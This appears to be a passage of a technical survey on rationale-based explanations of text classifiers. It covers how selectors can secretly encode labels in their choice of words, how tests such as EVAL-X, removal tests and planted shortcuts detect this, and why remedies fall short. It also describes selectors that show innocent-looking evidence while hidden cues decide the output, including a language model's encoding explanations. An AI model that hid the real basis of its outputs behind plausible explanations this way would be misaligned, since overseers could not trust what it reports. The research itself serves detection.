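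The scores are most reliable when researchers compare several explanations of one fixed model at the same length, with random selections as a reference, because every explanation is then tested on a model with the same odd reactions to broken text. But the counterfactual-training results suggest that those reactions can favour some methods over others. Comparisons between models are much less reliable, because differences in the models' default answers and in how they handle fragments directly affect the scores.

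Zhou and Shah would prefer to judge explanations by what they help people do, such as finding a spurious pattern or auditing a system for fairness, though they note that recent studies cast doubt on all these uses. Deletion scores are still the usual choice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as widely adopted, reliable and effective. Researchers now also run deletion tests on language models' explanations of their own answers. However, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) argues that sufficiency mainly reflects the influence of the text outside the rationale.

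## How a selector can pass on its decision through the words it picks

The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the rationale, but the selector reads the complete text. Suppose the selector classifies each review itself, then passes on the first word if the result is *positive* and the last word if it is *negative*. From "The sequel looks lovely, but the story is dull and I left before the end", the predictor receives the word "end" and fourteen blanks. With training on such inputs, the predictor learns to output *positive* when the first word is kept and *negative* when the last word is kept, so it is right whenever the selector is.

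By the usual convention, "end" is a faithful rationale, and its sufficiency is 0, but it doesn't explain why the review is negative. This is label encoding, where the predictor infers the label from which text was selected rather than from what the text says.

The training objective can even favour a selector that passes on its decision this way. Under the penalties of Lei and colleagues, "the story is dull" has a penalty of 8λ₁, while "end" has a penalty of 3λ₁, for one word and one switch in the mask. If both selections lead to the correct label, the objective favours "end".

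In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave the reverse of this example and called the fault degeneration. The selector could pick a full stop from positive texts and a comma from negative ones. This code does not depend on position, so it makes little difference whether the unselected words are blanked out or removed. In one of their experiments, a jointly trained model had to explain a negative rating for a beer's appearance. The reviewer had compared the beer to swamp water, but the model selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

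### Why one word can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, worked out what joint training rewards in general, for images and tables as well as for text. They call each pixel, number or word a feature. Training maximises

E[log *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)) − λ *R*(*s*)],

where *s* is the mask, *m*(*x*, *s*) is the input with the unselected features blanked out, *q* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label *y*, and *R* is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. Their first lemma concerns noise-free labels, meaning that the input fully determines the label. If there are also no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

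The proof works by counting masks. With *D* features, *D* + 1 masks select at most one feature, including the mask that selects nothing. If there are *K* classes and *K* ≤ *D*, each class can have its own mask. The selector classifies the input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the mask. Because the labels are noise-free, the predictor can give the correct label a probability of 1, which maximizes the first term. A solution that selects more features cannot improve that term and incurs a larger penalty, so it cannot be the best.

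The review has fifteen words, so it has sixteen such masks, far more than two labels require. A thousand classes would need at most four selected words, because fifteen words allow 1,941 masks with four or fewer selected.

Labels are usually noisy, and a further lemma covers this case. The mask can then encode a level of confidence instead of a class. Selecting at most two words from the review allows 121 masks, enough to give the probability of *negative* to the nearest percentage point.

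These lemmas describe the best solution, which networks may fail to find. They also assume a penalty on every selected feature. A model that has to keep a fixed share of the text gains nothing by shrinking its selection to one word, but it has more possible selections with which to encode its decision. For example, it can select exactly three of fifteen words in 455 ways.

Jethani and colleagues' second lemma is about features that only determine which other features matter. In their example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other test is informative. If it is abnormal, heart imaging should inform the prediction, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can then tell from the kind of image whether troponin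 was abnormal. Selecting troponin as well would add a penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution leaves it out. A doctor would see relevant evidence but would not learn that troponin determined which image was selected.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, one of which decided which group of the others produced the label. Two published joint training methods, L2X and INVASE, selected the deciding feature for between 24% and 62% of the inputs, although according to the lemma they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attributed this to incomplete training for INVASE and, for L2X, to a selection limit loose enough that including the feature carried no penalty.

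### How training can drift into a code

A selector can come to signal the label through the words it picks without anyone designing it to. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way the selector samples text. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, which is unrelated to sentiment. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop in 40 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones (the numbers are invented). Two thirds of the reviews that reach the predictor as a full stop are then positive, so training moves the predictor towards *positive* for a full stop. Picking the full stop now lowers the loss in positive reviews and raises it in negative ones, which strengthens the selector's bias. The full stop is statistically independent of the label in the data, but not in the sample that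 the selector has drawn.

To show how readily a predictor learns such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained a selector without any reward for correct predictions, so that it picked 10% of each beer review more or less at random. They then trained a predictor to classify a beer's aroma as good or bad from these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy, close to a classifier trained on full reviews. The full-review classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments carried little sentiment and that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

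Their conclusion is plausible, but both figures have problems. The 95% is accuracy on the training reviews. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, where a code between selector and predictor would still work, so it had largely memorised fragments. The 58% probably understates the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text classifier had never trained on texts with nine tenths of the words missing. The experiment does show that high training accuracy is not a reliable sign that a selector has picked real evidence.

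### Classifying a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, and let it select only one pixel per image. Its predictor still classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, against 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit.

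To detect this, they built an evaluator called EVAL-X. It is a separate classifier, trained on images in which a coin flip decides for every pixel whether to keep it or blank it out:

max E[log *q*_eval(*y* | *m*(*x*, *r*))], with each *r*ⱼ equal to 0 or 1 with probability ½

The random mask *r* is independent of the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the pixel values. With ideal training, it estimates the true probability of each label given any subset of the pixels. Researchers then test it on the images masked by the selector. If its accuracy collapses, the selector's masks were carrying information that the visible pixels did not.

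| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the same digit. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor training rather than to the selector encoding its prediction. BASE-X, a jointly trained control that they built, signalled the digits 1 and 7 with a few pixels or none.

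Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on randomly masked images, as the evaluator does, and then rewards its selector for picking pixels from which that predictor can identify the digit. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot learn a code from them, and the selector can improve its reward only by picking informative pixels. The selected pixels mostly followed the strokes of the digit. In a second test, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X averaged 1.08, where 1 is best, and the three joint methods averaged 2.29 to 3.57.

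The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor and the evaluator learned from the same kind of masked image. Coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so EVAL-X practically never trained on an image with one pixel, and some of the collapse could come from unfamiliar input. This hardly matters for L2X, since a perfect evaluator would also do badly with one pixel, but it makes the figures of about 50% for INVASE and BASE-X harder to interpret. On their artificial data, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of features, and the evaluator came close to matching them. But those data have only eleven features, so coin flips produce every subset regularly, whereas they would practically never leave as little of a long document as a short rationale does.

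ROAR, which retrains a classifier on the altered inputs, does not detect this problem. If the masks encode the selector's decision, the new classifier learns the code too. In the opening example, a classifier retrained on reviews reduced to their first or last word would soon be as accurate as the original predictor, and the selections would look informative.

### Signs of encoding in text classifiers

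Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in text by training select-then-predict models on six datasets and having another network predict each model's decision from the masks alone, without any of the words. The table shows the percentage of decisions the network guessed correctly. A dash means the model's training did not converge.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
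|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 20News (twenty discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

On IMDB, the mask alone predicted 69.1% of the decisions made by the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues. For FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, it predicted 54.2%, barely above chance. Separate training did not help on Evidence Inference, where FRESH's masks revealed more about the decisions than the jointly trained model's did.

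A second probe used the rationale's length and crude counts of its commas, full stops, brackets and capital letters. On IMDB, these features predicted 57.8% of the joint model's decisions, while the same features of the full text predicted 51.2%. The corresponding figure for FRESH was 52.5%.

The label was partly recoverable from the mask, but the predictor may still have based its prediction on the words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing guarantees this.

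Masks can also reveal a decision when the selector isn't using them to pass it on. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end and praise at the beginning, a selector that only picks relevant words will pick late words from negative reviews. A mask is as long as its text, so the network could also use the length of the review. And if a model outputs one label more often than the others, guessing that label beats the chance figures in the table. The probe would be more informative with a baseline that accounted for these effects, such as the masks of a selector trained without any access to labels. A stronger test is to change the selected words while keeping their positions and see whether the predictor's output stays the same.

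### Separating the words from the choice of words

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, observe that a rationale carries information both in the selected words and in the selector's choice of those positions. Let *v* be a set of positions, **x**ᵥ = *a* the words found there, and *E*ᵥ a variable that is 1 if the selector picked exactly *v* and 0 otherwise. Under their definition, an explanation is encoding if, for some rationales that actually occur, the label *y* still depends on *E*ᵥ once the words **x**ᵥ are known.

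In the opening example, *v* is the last position and *a* is "end". Perhaps half of the reviews that finish with "end" are negative. Among those where the selector picked this word, every review it classified correctly is negative. The choice adds information that the word lacks, so the explanation is encoding. A selector that always passes on the last word may be useless, but it is not encoding, because its choice never varies. The late-complaint selector is not encoding either if knowing that it picked the complaint adds no information beyond the complaint itself.

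The definition also covers cases where the selected word looks like plausible evidence. Reviews might mention both a film and the writer's day, with "The movie was not great" in one and "My day was terrible, but the movie was good" in another. The word "terrible" usually goes with a bad verdict, though here it may describe the day. A selector could infer the verdict on the film, then pass on "terrible" whenever that verdict is bad. Readers would not suspect this, because a strongly negative word fits a negative label.

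Puli and colleagues then ask which tests would detect this kind of selector. They use a small artificial problem with three fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* = 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9, and if *c* = 0, it equals *b* with probability 0.9. An encoding selector reads *c* and shows only the coin that the label depends on. Someone who knows how the selector chose the coin can predict the label with 90% accuracy, but a person told only that *a* = 1 would give the label a 0.7 probability of being 1, because *a* is irrelevant half of the time.

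EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability of the correct label given the displayed values. The probabilities above give these scores, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

| What the explanation displays | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | no | −0.33 |
| *a* if *c* = 1, otherwise *b* | yes | −0.44 |
| always *a* | no | −0.61 |
| always *c* | no | −0.69 |

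The best-scoring explanation hides nothing, and Puli and colleagues prove that no explanation that reaches EVAL-X's optimum is encoding. But the encoding explanation scores higher than both of the non-encoding one-coin explanations, so if a researcher insists on short rationales, as nearly everyone does, an encoding one can score highest. REAL-X optimises the same kind of score with a penalty λ for each selected input. In this example, the encoding selection becomes its best solution when λ is between about 0.12 and 0.25. REAL-X therefore prevents the selector from encoding its decision in arbitrary positions, but a strict enough length penalty can still make it leave out the input that determines which others matter.

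Tests that remove the rationale do worse. When *c* = 1, removing *a* leaves *b* and *c*, which can't predict the label better than a coin toss. Under a removal test, this counts as proof that the rationale held all the evidence, so the encoding selector gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues show this for ROAR and FRESH, which they treat as removal tests.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, builds on a direct measure of the extra information, the average mutual information between *E*ᵥ and *y* given the displayed values. This measure is zero exactly when an explanation is not encoding. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, even though their prompt had asked for explanations without encoding. The measure requires estimating how likely the selector was to make each choice given the displayed words, which is much harder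 for long texts than for three coins.

### Whether human rationales close the channel

Rationale supervision should discourage the selector from using crude codes to pass on its decision. If annotators marked "the story is dull" and the selector picks only "end", the supervision term adds a large penalty. A selector that reproduced the human marks perfectly could not use full stops and commas as signals unless annotators had marked them that way.

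A selector trained on human rationales could still pick words other than the ones it based its decision on. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review *negative* because, in the training data, "Iran" went with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to *positive*. But annotators avoid marking a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so a selector trained on their marks passes on "disappointed" instead.

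The predictor has good reason to output *negative* for "disappointed" because of when the selector picks it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 reviews contain the word and 60 of them are negative. If the selector picks it in 55 of those reviews, 50 of them negative, then the probability of a negative label is 0.60 when the word occurs and 0.91 when the selector has picked it. The decision depends on "Iran", but the model displays "disappointed", which readers will take for an innocent misreading. Puli and colleagues call this encoding, because the choice of "disappointed" adds information about the label. Rationale supervision contributed by teaching the selector which words look acceptable.

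The same thing can happen without prejudice in the data, because annotators mark what supports the correct label. In the review of the sequel, they left "looks lovely" unmarked because the label was *negative*. They would have marked that phrase if the writer had enjoyed the film overall. A selector that imitates them has to work out the overall verdict before it can choose which phrases to mark, which leaves the predictor little to decide. A selector could avoid this only if annotators marked the evidence for every label.

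The annotation rules in e-SNLI tie the label even more closely to where the marks fall, because workers had to mark words in the premise for entailment and contradiction pairs but could not do so for neutral pairs. For example, if the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck", the label is *entailment* and a worker would probably mark "leans over". If the hypothesis were instead "A man is repairing his own truck" (an invented example), the label would be *neutral* and the interface would not allow any marks in the premise. To imitate the marks, the selector must therefore decide whether the pair is neutral before it selects anything from the premise.

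A predictor could infer the label from whether any of the premise was selected. If the premise is empty, the pair is neutral, and otherwise it is entailment or contradiction. If the three labels are equally common, a predictor that uses this rule and guesses between entailment and contradiction would be right two thirds of the time without reading any of the words, compared with one third by chance. The rule also works when the human marks are perfect, so imitating them better makes the signal clearer. It only requires an input format that keeps the two sentences apart.

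The rules imply that the human marks reveal neutral pairs, but whether trained predictors use this pattern is an empirical question, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not include e-SNLI in their probes. The results of DeYoung and colleagues are consistent with predictors using the pattern but don't confirm it. On e-SNLI, supervision greatly raised the joint model's overlap with the human marks and slightly raised its label score, which could happen whether the model learned to find better evidence or to signal the label through the premise. A useful test would move the selected words to other positions, or fill an empty premise with neutral words from the original, and count how many labels change.

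### Remedies and their limits

Yu and colleagues proposed an adversary that reads the text left over. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which receives only the unselected words and trains to predict the label from them. The selector's cost gains the term

max(*L*ₚ − *L*_c + *h*, 0),

where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss, *L*_c is the complement predictor's loss and *h* is the required gap between them. In the opening example, the selector passes on "end" and leaves "the story is dull" behind. Both networks predict well, with losses of perhaps 0.1 each, so for *h* = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks both complaints instead, the complement predictor can do no better than guess between two labels. Its loss rises to about 0.69, and the penalty disappears.

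Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution of this game is a selection that is sufficient, compact and leaves no adequate evidence behind. They report that the adversary improved both the accuracy and the rationales of the earlier design. The adversary matters even more for a variant in which a classifier first predicts the label from the full text and passes that prediction to the selector. This variant helps accuracy, but they warn that it makes degeneration worse, because the selector already has the label and only needs to encode it. A selector trained to imitate e-SNLI's marks is in nearly the same position, except that it has to predict the label itself.

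The adversary checks that the evidence is in the rationale, but the predictor may still ignore it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a selector that runs an ordinary classifier on the whole text and then passes on one word at the start for *positive* and two for *negative*. They argue that it could get past the adversary by also selecting all the genuine evidence, while the predictor still relied only on the opening words.

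This objection is slightly too strong for the model Yu and colleagues define. They blank out the selected words in place, so the complement predictor can detect whether the second word is missing and could learn the code too. The code would be harder for it to detect if the selector signalled the label by which word it picked, such as a full stop for one label and a comma for the other, because the gap would look similar for both.

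Liu and colleagues instead train the predictor against an attacker, a second selector that searches each text for a passage that makes the predictor output the wrong label. They train the predictor to give every class equal probability on those passages. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from any negative review, and training removes the association. Assuming the attacker can compute any function, they prove that such an attack always exists for a meaningless pattern. They report that, on six text and two graph datasets, their method clearly outperformed recent alternatives and matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024.

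Real reviews may complicate this. In the review of the sequel, an attacker looking for evidence of *positive* would find "looks lovely", which is genuine praise. Training the predictor to be indifferent to that phrase would weaken its response to real evidence. This problem is more common when many texts contain evidence for both sides, as film reviews often do.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that any check on the predictor is enough. They describe a selector that runs a hidden classifier, then passes on the three most negative words if the result is *negative* or the three most positive if it is *positive*. The rationale would look excellent and pass most inspections, but the hidden classifier would already have made the decision. They conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand how the selector chose it.

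They tested how far that is true of two models, one by Lei and colleagues and one by Bastings and colleagues, on film-review sentences from SST. They replaced one word at a time with a close synonym, such as "writer" with "author", and looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. People judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements kept the sentiment, and that the same rationale would still support the label in all 91. Yet the selection changed in 23% of cases for the first model and 34% for the second, which was more accurate. In the second model, only 30% of the changes affected the replaced word, and the rest were elsewhere in the sentence, often five or more words away.

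A changing selection means that words outside the rationale influence what the rationale contains, but it isn't in itself evidence of a code, since a selector may switch between equally good pieces of evidence. In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections, then had to match two selections to the versions of a sentence before and after a replacement. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would have given about 40.

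## Tests in which the true cause is planted

On natural text, researchers cannot check a rationale against the words a trained classifier relies on, because nobody knows which words those are. The running example avoided this problem by stipulating that the classifier depended on "sequel". With a real classifier, researchers can add a cue or a distractor to the texts, establish whether the model uses it, and check whether the rationale shows it.

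High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the planted cue if the original content also predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an image dataset in which the background perfectly matched the label, dog or bird. A classifier trained on it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so the background could not be assumed to be the true cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between the original content and the label before they add a cue. They keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, so without the cue no classifier can have an expected accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, and a classifier that ignored the cue would have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching 55% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews.

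### A punctuation mark that goes with the label

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, planted a weaker cue to test whether a selector picks text that merely correlates with the label. They split 25,000 IMDB film reviews at random into two halves and added a comma or a full stop before each sentence, with each mark standing for one label. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In the validation reviews it matched half of the time, which made it useless. In the two halves of the test set it matched only 10% and 30% of the time, so a model that relied on the marks would mostly be wrong.

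"Invariant Rationalization" compares its method, INVRAT, with its own version of Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model. The jointly trained model selected the planted mark in 78.24% of the test reviews, and its accuracy was 78.90% on the validation reviews and 72.25% on the test reviews. INVRAT never selected the mark, and its accuracy was 86.65% on the validation reviews and 87.05% on the test reviews.

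INVRAT adds a second predictor, which receives the rationale and also the information about which half the review came from. The selector's cost is

*L*₁ + λ *h*(*L*₁ − *L*₂),

where *L*₁ is the ordinary predictor's loss, *L*₂ is the informed predictor's loss and *h* is an increasing function. Suppose that the rationale is a single planted mark. The ordinary predictor can learn only that the mark is right 80% of the time, for an average loss of 0.50. The informed predictor knows whether to trust it 90% or 70%, and its average loss is 0.47. The selector pays for the difference. "The story is dull" means the same in both halves, so selecting it costs nothing extra.

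The comparison favours INVRAT, because it can use the difference between the two halves to learn that the mark is unreliable, and the older model cannot. With natural data, someone has to find a way to divide the texts so that the bad cue varies between groups. For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues suggest dividing by brand of beer.

### Showing a bad cue and hiding it

The 78% reflects a failure of the model more than of the rationales. The joint model's accuracy was lower where the marks pointed to the wrong label, which suggests that it used them. If so, highlighting them was correct, and a developer who saw a comma highlighted in review after review would have found the fault. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting such features may faithfully reflect the model's behaviour.

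A rationale fails when the mark determined the output but the rationale shows the reader something else. A selector could classify a review as positive because of the comma, then pass on only "looks lovely". The share of rationales that contain the mark cannot reveal this, because it is zero both for a model that ignores the mark and for one that uses it but leaves it out of the rationale. Accuracy can help tell them apart. INVRAT did equally well on reviews with uninformative marks and reviews with misleading ones, whereas a selector that relied on the marks should have done worse on the misleading ones.

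### Misleading sentences

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted a distractor only at test time. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the source text. They added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to positive beer reviews. The distractor doesn't change the correct label, so a good selector should leave it out. The table gives accuracy in percent (F1 for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset) before and after the attack, averaged over insertion at the beginning and at the end. The select-then-predict model is VIB, which penalises the selector for departing from a preset rationale length.

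| Dataset | BERT with the full text | VIB, labels only | VIB with rationale supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | no human rationales |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | no human rationales |

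Selecting text protected the model strongly on the beer reviews and somewhat on FEVER. On SQuAD, the model that selects text lost fewer points than the full-text model but still ended with a lower score.

VIB lost 3 to 9 more points under attack with rationale supervision than without it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision does not guarantee robustness. However, supervision had raised the scores on clean text, and the attack removed that gain, leaving the scores almost the same as without supervision.

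When the distractor stood at the beginning of a FEVER passage, the supervised model selected the human-marked evidence in 88% of cases, compared with 66% without supervision. But it also selected the distractor more often, in 88% of cases compared with 56%. It had learned to pick sentences that look like evidence for the claim, and the distractor imitates such a sentence. The supervised model was 92.4% accurate when it selected the evidence without the distractor, 85.5% when it selected both, and 74.1% when it selected only the distractor.

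Hotel reviews were the only dataset on which selecting text made results much worse. When Chen and colleagues inserted a remark that a car was dirty or clean, the selector picked that adjective 98.5% of the time, although the label concerned the hotel's cleanliness. This bad cue is visible in the rationale, so a reader who sees "dirty" there can look up what was dirty.

Chen and colleagues also trained the selector to leave out two random Wikipedia sentences that they had inserted into each passage. Accuracy on attacked FEVER passages rose from 82.6% to 87.0% without supervision and from 81.4% to 86.1% with it, although random sentences do not resemble the tailored distractors. They propose such attacks for evaluating rationale models. The attacks measure whether a selector avoids a distractor, but a distractor could sway the selector without appearing in the rationale, and their capture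 rate would count that as a success.

### Withholding the text that the answer requires

In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Holvoet (2025) kept the predictor from receiving text that it needs, instead of adding a cue. Judging whether a document supports a claim requires reading the claim, and a BERT classifier trained on the FEVER documents alone reached a test accuracy of 0.56, against 0.92 with the claim. Holvoet then trained VIB with a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector picked.

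The resulting models selected none of the claim and still reached a test accuracy of 0.80 when they kept 10% of the text and 0.78 when they kept 20%. Their predictors received only fragments of documents that do not reveal the label, so the selectors, which read the claim, must have been encoding the label in their selections. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the rationale consisted of "papua" six times, "guinea" twice, "indonesia" and "indonesian", and the model correctly output *supported*.

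Holvoet defines the degree of unfaithfulness as

*u* = acc(φ(*r*)) − acc(φ\*(*r*)),

where φ is the predictor that trained with the selector, φ\* is a predictor that trained without it (here the full-text BERT classifier), and both receive the same rationales *r*. On the validation data, the penalised models scored 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33.

Models trained without the penalty sometimes behaved the same way. The best runs had a *u* of 0.03 and 0.07, but the average over seven runs was 0.21 for rationales of 10% and 0.11 for rationales of 20%. These models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point. Some runs that selected 2% to 4% of it still had a test accuracy between 0.75 and 0.77.

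The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because short rationales are out-of-distribution inputs for φ\*. The result for the penalised models does not depend on φ\*, because 0.80 is far above what the documents alone allow. The evidence from MultiRC, where Holvoet withheld the question and the answer, is much weaker, since *u* is only 0.03 and 0.08.

She also tried a remedy, a loss that penalises differences between the outputs of φ and φ\*. It lowered the average *u* to 0.08 and 0.03, which is expected because the loss targets nearly the same quantity. Better evidence that it works is that every run with this loss selected at least 60% of the claim.

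### Planted shortcuts for attribution methods

Attribution methods explain a finished classifier, and Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol for testing them:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, for example an invented word that determines the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and set the labels accordingly. Add these texts to the dataset, which makes it 20% larger, and build a test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
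3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first labels nearly all of the new test set correctly and that the second does no better than chance. The first then uses the shortcut, and nothing else in the texts gives the label away.
5. Let each attribution method rank the words.
6. Compute the share of the *k* top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, where *k* is the shortcut's length.

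The check in step 4 succeeded. Classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the new test sets, and those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Besides the single word, the researchers planted two shortcuts of two words each. In one, the invented word determines the label only if a second invented word also occurs in the text. In the other, both label words occur and their order determines the label. The table gives the precision from step 6 on SST-2 for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

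| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | .95 | .50 | .51 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | .28 | .23 | .28 | .41 | .44 | .42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | .76 | .92 | .29 | .58 | .31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | .84 | .85 | .98 | .88 | .77 |

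The gradient for a word is a vector, and the methods in the first two rows differ only in how they reduce it to one number. For BERT, one of them is the best method and the other is among the worst. The ranking also differs from the one based on deletion scores, where LIME usually beat gradients. Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient vector for BERT, but each result comes from a single training run.

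### When the model selects its own text

The first four steps carry over to a select-then-predict model, but a missing shortcut then means something different. An attribution method that omits the planted word misdescribes the classifier without changing how it works, whereas a selector is part of the model. If the predictor never receives the planted word and the model still labels nearly every text correctly, the selector must be signalling the label, because nothing else in the text predicts it. Planted data can therefore prove encoding, which natural text rarely allows. The control needs more care, because a model trained without the planted shortcut may have created one of its own, as in the full-stop example of Liu and colleagues.

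Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on the REINFORCE model of Lei and colleagues and the HardKuma model. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. All the models were more than 97% accurate, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. One HardKuma model tended to select the first few words, but even that selection included some articles. An ordinary classifier gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

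In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The rationales again consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included some from the uninformative half, especially with the REINFORCE model. A reader would wrongly conclude that these articles had influenced the prediction. The predictor could have used any planted word in the rationale, but the word's presence there does not show that it did.

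Little in their training pushed these models to hide the cue, because one article was the easiest way to convey the label. Holvoet's penalty discouraged that method, and her models learned another. Rationale supervision can create similar pressure, as in the example of the film about Iran.

### Newer uses, and cues that nobody planted

Recent work applies the design to other kinds of models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants actors' names in film reviews, traces their effect inside a language model and uses the result to compare attribution methods. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies the design to language models' written reasoning. It counts the reasoning as shortcut reasoning if the answer passes only while a planted hint or loophole is present.

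Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested image classifiers with three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background that goes with the label and a colour cast over the whole image. Training the explanations to match an outline of the object raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, so a model can evidently learn to give better-looking explanations while its decisions hardly change. Training on images that show only the object raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less against the colour cast, which also covers the object. They chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on those same test images, so these accuracy gains are optimistic.

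Planted cues are much simpler than natural ones. An invented word that always determines the label is about as easy to learn, and to find, as a cue can be. In the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient × input found the single word every time, but its precision was only .35 when the word depended on a second one. Natural shortcuts can be longer. Bastings and colleagues cite work on sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where no single word gives the label away. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, the popular method SHAP assigned a watermark more influence the larger its lettering was, although developers most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. Some cues leave nothing to highlight, as when a classifier outputs *positive* because a certain word is absent.

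Finding a planted word is an easy test, so a method that passes it may still miss subtler causes. Chang and colleagues also trained INVRAT on beer reviews that kept the natural correlation between aspect ratings, which Lei and colleagues had tried to reduce. INVRAT had avoided every planted comma and full stop, but on these reviews, when it selected 20 words, between 42% and 57% of them came from outside the sentences that annotators had assigned to the relevant aspect. For Lei and colleagues' model, the figures were 66% to 86%.

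## Comparing models trained with and without human rationales

Training on human rationales raised agreement with human marks on most ERASER datasets. A model with higher agreement may have learned to rely on the marked words, or it may select them while still basing its predictions on others, such as "sequel".

To measure the effect of human rationales, researchers compare a model trained with them to one trained without them. Both models need the same architecture, texts and, if they select text, rationale length. Results vary with the random initialization, so researchers have to train each model several times, and they should tune both equally hard. An extra loss term changes training regardless of which words it favours, so a careful comparison also includes a model trained with the wrong words marked. A better faithfulness score is weak evidence of faithfulness if the model was trained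 to improve that score.

### Gains in accuracy

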